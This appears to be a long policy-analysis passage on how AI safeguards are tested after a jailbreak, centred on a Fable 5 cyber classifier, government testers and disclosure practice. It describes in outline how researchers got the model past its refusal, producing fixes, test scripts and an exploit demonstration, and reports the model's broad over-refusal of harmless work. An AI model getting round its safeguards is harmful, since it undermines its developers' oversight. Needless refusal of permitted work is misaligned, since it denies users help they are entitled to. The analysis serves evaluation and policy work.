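Anthropic's tests show how uncertain these measurements can be. After finding weaknesses in an older pair of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one that reads each answer together with the request. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the old system and reported that these took 27 hours on average. They found only one against the new system, which reportedly took 100 hours. Because the 100 hours is one person's estimate of one success, it is weak evidence of a large improvement.

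The researchers also counted serious vulnerabilities per query, which uses more of the data. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one, a drop of slightly more than half in the rate. But with so few vulnerabilities, chance could easily explain the drop. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the new system about a quarter of the time.

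Who does the testing can matter just as much. In the bounty programme for a later, cheaper version, nobody found a jailbreak that answered every target question in enough detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty result alone would have made universal jailbreaks seem harder to find than they were.

Comparisons over several years are also difficult because the testers improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If a new system takes as long to break as an old one did, its safeguards may still be stronger, because the attackers were better. To separate the two effects, the team would have to attack the old system again with its current methods, which is possible only if the developer has kept a working copy.

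## How dangerous was the blocked behaviour, and what does blocking it cost?

Anthropic says the behaviour its retrained classifier blocks gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. If that is right, the fix could pass every test and still prevent almost no harm. The fix also makes Fable 5 interrupt harmless coding work more often.

A jailbreak's capability gain is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Suppose a jailbroken model finds 12 flaws in a program. If a free scanner finds the same 12, the capability gain is zero, and an attacker whose jailbreak is blocked can use the scanner instead. If the scanner finds only nine of them, the gain is the other three. The block rate could be 99% in both cases, because it doesn't measure capability gain.

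### The weaker-model comparison

The best public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to produce repairs. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

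Anthropic then checked whether less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It says many did, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration. The eight models it names include Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

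This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. A test of easy flaws can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, because both can find them. To find out whether the technique unlocks abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have, someone would have to try it on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't say whether it ran that kind of test.

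Anthropic also reports what the other models "could" do, but not how often they did it. If a weak model finds a flaw in one attempt out of 20 and Fable 5 finds it in 19, both could find it, but Fable 5 would be much more useful to an attacker with thousands of programs to search. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether its testers told the weaker models where to look.

The company had a strong interest in the result because its two most capable models were offline under an order it disputed, and it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* put its latest valuation above $900 billion. That interest doesn't make the comparison wrong, and anyone with Amazon's report could easily check most of it, since the other models are widely available. But no independent replication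 appears to be public, and in mid-June Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

### Ordinary defence, or a way into Mythos?

Moussouris concluded that the requests worked because they were defensive. Defenders need AI models to fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and write tests that confirm them, so she argued that any attempt to block this behaviour would only weaken the model for defence. But in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she acknowledged that someone could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code that demonstrates an attack, in several stages.

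Many security professionals shared her view. SC Media counted 126 signatures on an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls. The signatories considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also wrote that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. They were judging from their experience with similar models, so the letter is not a replication.

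Some security professionals also criticised the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said its statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. There is a tension in the letter, because if other models do this work equally well, defenders lose little when Fable 5 goes offline. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down offensive abilities that they had previously described as a threat.

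The government has put much less of its case on record. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned in his letter of 12 June that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Straits Times reported that the letter contained no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be accurate, since Lutnick could name a danger without explaining how Amazon's finding made it worse. His public statement on lifting the controls, quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), doesn't assess the jailbreak's severity either.

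Unnamed sources went further, saying in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The two claims differ considerably, and neither came with public evidence.

An official also told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Someone who holds this view could accept Anthropic's whole comparison and still worry, because the danger lies in the model behind the classifier, and one gap in the classifier suggests there may be others. Anthropic agrees that the underlying model is powerful, saying it can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other. The dispute is over how much of that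 ability the technique gave users access to, and testing the technique on harder flaws would help settle the question.

Officials may also have had a worry unrelated to Amazon's report. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* says the controls followed suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. If those suspicions were one reason for the controls, retraining Fable 5's classifier would not address them.

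### How far past the fence?

Anthropic's classifier has a safety margin, so it starts blocking while requests are still probably harmless. An attacker can therefore get past it and still be far from anything dangerous. Similarly, if a park puts a fence 20 metres from a cliff edge, a visitor who climbs over and walks two metres has broken the rules but is in little danger of falling.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak mostly unlocks behaviour inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The company classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. A known-attack test can't check that judgement, because it measures how often an attack gets through, not what behaviour the attack unlocks.

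Most of Amazon's finding fits the minor category. In a list of uses published after the redeployment, Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual use. The exploit demonstration seems to fall outside the minor category because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, although the harm was probably small if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

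Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, a high-risk request can become low-risk even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

### The draft severity scale

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System is an established way to rate the severity of software flaws. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks, so Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four axes.

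| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

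The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Otherwise, assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the risk, for example because the developer has no quick way to stop the technique.

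Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that a jailbroken model found the flaw that month and that no other tool could have. The capability gain would then be large. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, lowering the total. But assessors could then raise the level, because the draft lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software among the reasons for doing so.

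A jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects that flaw, so the user gains no capability. The rating is CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing it would have done before scanners could detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates it CJS-4.

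The rating of Amazon's finding depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, even though press coverage has made the technique easy to discover. If the technique did open Mythos's full cyber abilities, the finding could be near the top of the scale. The floor wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it prevents assessors from lowering a calculated level but not from giving capability gain a low score.

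Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools in its baseline, which creates another problem. Suppose five companies' models all have the same weakness, so attackers can get the same help from any of them. If each company measures its own model against the other four, all five could truthfully report a capability gain of zero, and none would have much reason to fix the weakness.

So it matters who does the scoring. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. A developer knows its safeguards best, but it benefits from a low score. The researchers who report a jailbreak may benefit from a high one, and a government that has already restricted a model has an interest in justifying that decision. Amazon has several of these interests, since it reported the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic and is helping to draft the scale.

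The developer could reasonably publish a provisional score on each axis while an evaluation institute repeats the weaker-model comparison. The institute could publish which models it tried, how many attempts each had and how often they succeeded, without revealing the technique. If the institute's score for capability gain differed from the developer's, readers could see both.

### What false positives cost

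Anthropic gives no figure for the increase in false positives during routine coding and debugging. If, for example, users sent a million harmless requests and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 3%, the classifier would block 30,000 of them instead of 10,000.

Suppose attackers use the reported technique 100 times in the same period. The old classifier stops 20 of these attempts and the new one stops 99. For each of the 79 additional attacks it stops, the new classifier blocks about 250 additional harmless requests (20,000 ÷ 79 ≈ 253). That could be justified if each attack would have led to a serious break-in. It is not justified at any block rate if the attackers can get the same output from a free model.

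Small false-alarm rates also add up over a working day. If a programmer sends 50 harmless requests and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%. At 3%, it is about 78%. In practice, false alarms would mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as those who repair security flaws.

Moussouris had correctly predicted that fixing the behaviour would get in the way of harmless work. She was probably wrong that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed", at least if Anthropic's figure of over 99% is accurate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier hampers defenders while attackers carry on with foreign and open models. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos.

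Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same flaws as Fable 5. If attackers lose little from the block because weaker models can find these flaws, then so do defenders doing the same tasks. False alarms do more harm on harder work, when a programmer who needs Fable 5 is switched to a weaker model partway through.

A block rate means little without a false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything scores 100%. At its June launch, Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to tests by the company Vals AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the questions it refused could be answered by Opus 4.8, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

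Exam questions like these are mostly harmless, so outsiders can use the refusals to estimate roughly how broadly the classifiers blocked. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. All these figures predate the retrained classifier. Rerunning the same tests in July, and counting only the coding tasks, would have given outsiders an estimate of how much more harmless coding work the retrained classifier blocked.

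### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards instead reduced what they blocked. Blocking almost all biology at launch had let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. With the retrained classifier, Fable 5 could help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give clinicians more support.

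The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't yet use Fable 5 for drug development. Legitimate work in these fields can look dangerous. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The argument for broad blocking is stronger for biological weapons than for Amazon's technique. Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. A gain that large may justify accepting even many false positives for a while.

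The 85% drop in biology fallbacks that Anthropic measured counts harmful and harmless requests together, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier still catches. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 requests to the weaker model, 40 of them harmful, and the new one sends 150, a drop of 85%. If those 150 include all 40 harmful requests, the classifier has become much better at telling the two kinds apart, but if they include only six, it has just become more lenient towards everything.

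Anthropic itself checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful content, and the announcement mentions no outside test. In June, Anthropic promised to share new safeguards for independent testing, but that promise may not cover this case. It concerned safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and Anthropic made this change to reduce false positives. An outside test would have been just as useful here, because a looser classifier is at least as likely as a tighter one to let harmful content through.

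## How independent is a government test, and does passing it certify anything?

An outside test is worth more than a developer's own mainly because the tester has less to gain from a good result. CAISI and UK AISI only partly meet that condition. Governments fund both, but developers decide what the testers can see and supply many of the test requests. CAISI also belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5. Neither institute certifies models, so a developer whose fix does well in their tests gets only a favourable finding.

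### Who pays, who grants access and who publishes

Government testers don't need the developer's money, but the developer still has some influence over their findings because it chooses what they test and can refuse them access next time.

| Question | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The US government; Anthropic has offered staff and computing power | The UK government |
| Who grants access? | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, voluntarily |
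| Who picks the test requests? | Developers supply some; unknown for Fable 5 | Developers supply some, including the cyber queries for GPT-5.5 |
| Who can publish? | CAISI, unless officials stop it | UK AISI, though developers publish many of its findings |
| Who suffers from a bad result? | The developer, and sometimes the Commerce Department | The developer, and UK AISI if it loses access |

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, but it didn't say how large the allocation would be. If it were worth $5 million, which is purely an assumption, it would equal half of CAISI's annual budget. UK AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, so an allocation of that size would matter much less to it.

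Company staff who know the system might have noticed the configuration problem that stopped UK AISI from checking the final fix on GPT-5.5. But they could also steer testers towards the attacks that the classifier handles best, perhaps without meaning to. An institute could reduce this risk by letting them help set up the system but choosing the attacks and grading the answers itself. Computing power is harder to separate from influence, because an institute that plans its tests around a company's machines can't easily run them after a quarrel with the company.

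Relying on developers for access threatens a government tester's independence more than funding does. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and draft bills to change that had not passed by May 2026. UK AISI also relies on developers' goodwill, as Anthropic showed when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release. An institute that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

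Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. In July, UK AISI published cyber results for two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it could have run those tests without the developers' consent. Testers don't have that freedom with a classifier that runs on a company's own servers.

OpenAI chose the cyber queries for GPT-5.5, and a developer that chooses the queries can make a test too easy to pass. This weakened the result less than it might have, because UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every query, and a failure is still valid when the developer chose the queries.

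The last row of the table matters most for Fable 5. A finding on 12 June that the safeguards were strong would have undercut Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order, but by 29 June a finding that they were weak would have disrupted an agreement his department had spent two weeks negotiating. No public evidence shows that anyone pressed CAISI's researchers towards either answer, but their superiors had a stake in the result throughout.

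CAISI also has duties besides testing, which NIST says include representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. A body that promotes an industry can still test that industry's products honestly, but it has an extra reason to hope they pass. UK AISI has some of the same conflict, because UK ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain.

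### The June order and the halt on publishing

On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Gizmodo, it called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. Because the order says "up to", a company that handed over a model two days before launch would still be within the limit.

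The Center for AI Safety reported that the order divided responsibility for testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. CAISI did not get the central role in testing.

Days later, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI could keep testing models internally. Hindustan Times also ran the article, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work,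 but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

CAISI had lost control of its own announcements before. In May, it published new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page was gone within a week. The Journal's sources said the White House had told CAISI to remove it while officials finished the order.

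Politicians from both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 30 June, the day the Fable 5 controls ended. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking why officials had blocked the reports.

CAISI had already published results by then. NIST released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated another Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month. Part of Khanna's complaint was that CAISI had reportedly stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship in such reports.

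The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That was probably right about American models, but CAISI has published assessments since June, apparently only of Chinese models. Officials may have lifted the halt for foreign models, or it may never have applied to them.

The Kimi K3 evaluation states that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits. Oddly, Americans can read this finding about a Chinese product but no comparable finding about the retrained classifier on Fable 5, an American product.

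By November, officials had also asked staff at the renamed centre to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Did CAISI's test work as a licence?

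The Fable 5 case did involve a licence, but CAISI had no power to grant it. On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered any export, re-export or transfer of the models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the law does not settle whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

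Two further letters ended the requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the first, dated 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the second, dated 30 June, as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Neither letter granted a licence. Fable 5 came back because it no longer needed one, and another letter could presumably restore the requirement.

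In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. This matches his 12 June warning about foreign military intelligence. A retrained classifier addresses that danger only indirectly, because it can limit what a foreign intelligence officer gets from the model but can't stop the officer from opening an account.

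In a licensing system, passing the test has a known consequence. A learner who passes the driving test gets a licence, and the transport minister has no say in it. The government published no rule linking CAISI's result to the export controls, so the test was at most evidence for Lutnick's decision. He could have kept the controls after a good result or lifted them after a bad one.

In practice, the difference may not have felt large to Anthropic. Its best models were offline, and refusing the test would have made little sense as a negotiating tactic. Other developers probably drew the same lesson. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied without a formal order, although Gold quotes the company as saying that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". After 12 June, a company would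 have to consider that refusing a "voluntary" request could lead to another letter.

### Eighteen days, and no published standard

The arrangement's most obvious advantage is speed. The Fable 5 episode took 18 days from the order to the end of the controls. Developers can retrain a classifier in weeks, so a test that takes a year would usually describe a system that no longer exists.

CAISI's testers also have experience that few others can match. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It could also bring in evaluators from other parts of government.

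The same agreements allow testing in classified settings, which ordinary auditors can't offer. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group is using a particular jailbreak but can't reveal how it found out. Government testers could try that jailbreak on the retrained classifier and tell the developer only whether it worked. But the public would probably learn nothing about this test, even though it would be the most relevant one.

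The main objection is that nobody outside the negotiations knows what Fable 5 had to achieve. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" doesn't set a pass mark, so a rival planning a similar model couldn't work out from Lutnick's letters how many attacks its classifier had to stop, or which ones. In July, the Center for AI Safety relayed a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way of approving models, with CAISI and the NSA helping to set and monitor the standards. Anthropic had to satisfy the government when no such standard was public.

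NIST's description of the centre's work also doesn't mention any way to contest a finding. The original order had few checks either. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so that week, but the argument would apply equally to a competitor.

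Politics has affected the centre. In April, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over autonomous weapons. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. In the letter, Khanna writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him.

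This history could make CAISI's reported praise of Fable 5's safeguards more convincing, since CAISI's superiors had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But it also shows that the people who run the tests can lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the US system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes, and contrasts CAISI with UK AISI, the UK government's main office for this work.

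A stronger testing body would not satisfy everyone. David Sacks, the venture capitalist then advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whichever agency ran it.

### What an encryption certificate and a grounded aircraft have in common

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already runs a certification scheme for cryptographic modules, the pieces of software or hardware that encrypt data. Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) sets the security requirements for these modules, and US federal agencies have to use validated ones when they encrypt sensitive information.

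A company that wants validation hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against the published standard. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report. If they accept it, they issue a public certificate that names the module, its version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. If the company later changes the code, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the company has it revalidated.

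FIPS 140 testing is less financially independent than CAISI's, because the company being tested pays the laboratory. A public standard, accreditation of the laboratories and government review of their work compensate for this. Anthropic's offer of computing power would be less worrying if CAISI's tests had similar protections.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better comparison for a fix made after a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could push the nose down.

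In August 2020, the FAA published a preliminary summary of its review and a proposed rule listing the changes it would require, and invited comments. That November, it published the final rule, its answers to the comments, and a fuller account of the review. Airlines had to install the new software and make a test flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers again. The FAA also set new training requirements for pilots.

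| | FIPS 140 validation | 737 MAX return | Fable 5's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Published standard | Published safety rules and a list of changes | None published |
| What the result covers | A named version of a module | Named aircraft models with the listed changes | "Prior and new safeguards", with no version given |
| Public record | Certificate and a description of the module | The review, the rule and answers to comments | Anthropic's announcement and Lutnick's statements |
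| After a later change | The company seeks revalidation | The FAA must approve significant design changes | No published rule |

Both older systems have failed badly. Before the crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's original certification to Boeing's own employees, so even a regulator with full legal powers can come to depend on the company it regulates. In 2017, researchers showed that an encryption library from the chipmaker Infineon produced keys that attackers could break. Products containing the library had passed FIPS 140 validation, but a certificate only establishes that a product met a standard, and the standard can miss flaws.

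FIPS 140 has another weakness that would be worse for AI. When a company patches a flaw in a validated module, its customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August and released Fable 5.1 in September. If each change had needed months of review, Anthropic might have put off useful fixes to keep its certificate.

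A standard for classifiers would also be harder to write. An encryption algorithm has right answers, so a laboratory can feed in known data and check the output, but nobody can list in advance every prompt that a classifier should stop. A standard could instead set the amount of testing, for example a minimum number of attempts with the reported attack and a minimum number of hours of adaptive testing by people who have broken similar systems. The certificate would then state that a named configuration had withstood that much testing. This is a modest claim, but outsiders could understand it and compare it with others.

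### Who else could check a fix?

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers, including a right of access that CAISI and UK AISI lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and, if necessary, make the developer restrict or withdraw it. Those powers took effect in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice. The Act's procedures, however, suit a long investigation better than a two-week check of one retrained classifier.

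Some American states have looked to private auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for auditors of AI developers. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That comes closest to a true certificate, but if developers can choose among several certifiers, the most lenient one may get the most business. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct.

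However, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety plan may never test the classifier by attacking it. If the plan requires an outside retest after every serious jailbreak, the auditor could at least find out whether those retests took place.

Federal law could also override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included mandatory independent audits of frontier developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the draft would also override local laws on AI development while preserving those on how people use AI. A state law requiring audits of developers could easily count as a law on AI development and be overridden.

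The White House accord of September 2026, signed by six large technology companies, is voluntary and has no legal force. It includes an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to news reports at the time. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, the Associated Press reported.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access, could be the best placed to check a fix quickly. They could watch the developer retrain the classifier, attack it before release and confirm that users got the tested configuration, which would avoid the problem UK AISI had with GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in September. By November, OpenAI had "somewhat embedded evaluators", as the blogger Zvi put it in *AI #195*.

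The companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can end the arrangement, as the Associated Press noted, so an embedded evaluator may depend on the developer even more than a government institute does. A contract could help by letting the evaluators publish without the company's approval and by preventing the company from dismissing them for an unwelcome result.

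## What should a public statement about a tested fix say?

A public statement about a tested fix should say what the testers tried, on which system, what got through and when the result stops applying. Anthropic's announcement about Fable 5 and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 both leave out much of this. Existing guidance covers most of these points, although it was written mainly for larger tasks, such as assessing all of a model's safeguards or running a benchmark.

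### What existing guidance recommends

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. The first is to turn a usage rule into a requirement that testers can check. For example, a rule against launching cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop users from launching them, and ideally specifies which attackers the developer has in mind. The developer then lists its safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. UK AISI recommends that outsiders collect or assess the evidence, and sees value in publishing the explanation, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

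*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one includes several claims that announcements about fixes tend to leave out. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than the ones attackers will face, the testers must be more skilled than those attackers and have good reason to try hard, and the developer must correct any dangerous weakness within a month. The attackers are assumed to be novices with less than $30,000, so the argument wouldn't cover a skilled criminal group.

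*From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, covers public programmes for reporting ways to bypass AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies recommend that programmes define a clear scope, follow an internal search for weaknesses, and make reports easy for others to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. The Fable 5 attack had no such ID, so Anthropic could refer to it only as the technique in the Amazon report, and outsiders who hear about a similar jailbreak can't tell whether it is the same one.

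Guidance from 2026 deals more with numbers. CAISI drafted practices for automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on them until 31 March. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims, and not applying a result beyond the test's scope.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has published two documents on similar questions. The first, a list of practices and open questions, came out in February and is described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The second, *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. Both are about automated evaluations, which Australia's Department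 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement. Such tests therefore suit a replay of a known attack much better than an expert's search for new ones. In October, the AI Security Institute also published a post on technical best practice, but it covers frontier AI development as a whole.

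*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to describing what readers need to know after a fix. It recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration separately, instead of once per model. It also recommends that they give false-positive rates, say how easily people can get past the safeguards, and explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.

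### Twelve fields

A disclosure form based on this guidance could have 12 fields. Each claim needs its own form, because evidence for one claim can easily seem to support another.

The form starts by stating the exact claim in one sentence and naming whoever makes it. If a developer passes on an institute's opinion, the form should name both. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's "analyze and approve" statement would need a separate form.

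The configuration field lists the model, the classifier version, the threshold, the fallback model and the product surfaces (the places where people use the model). On 1 July, Fable 5 returned to four of Anthropic's own products, and the company said three outside cloud services would follow as soon as possible. Readers can't tell whether the test covered all seven. The same question arises for OpenAI, which acknowledges that its enforcement thresholds differ between surfaces.

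Anthropic has already set a good example of stating which harms are in scope. Its July list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block and allow also names some activities they don't cover, such as scams without malware, cheating in games and solving captchas. These exclusions matter because someone who gets Fable 5 to write a scam email hasn't necessarily found a fault in the cyber classifiers.

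The attacks field needs separate entries for replays of the known attack, variations on it, and new attacks that testers devised after learning about the fix. Each entry should give the number of different prompts, the total number of attempts and the number that got through. Writing "none" under new attacks is acceptable and more useful than leaving readers to guess.

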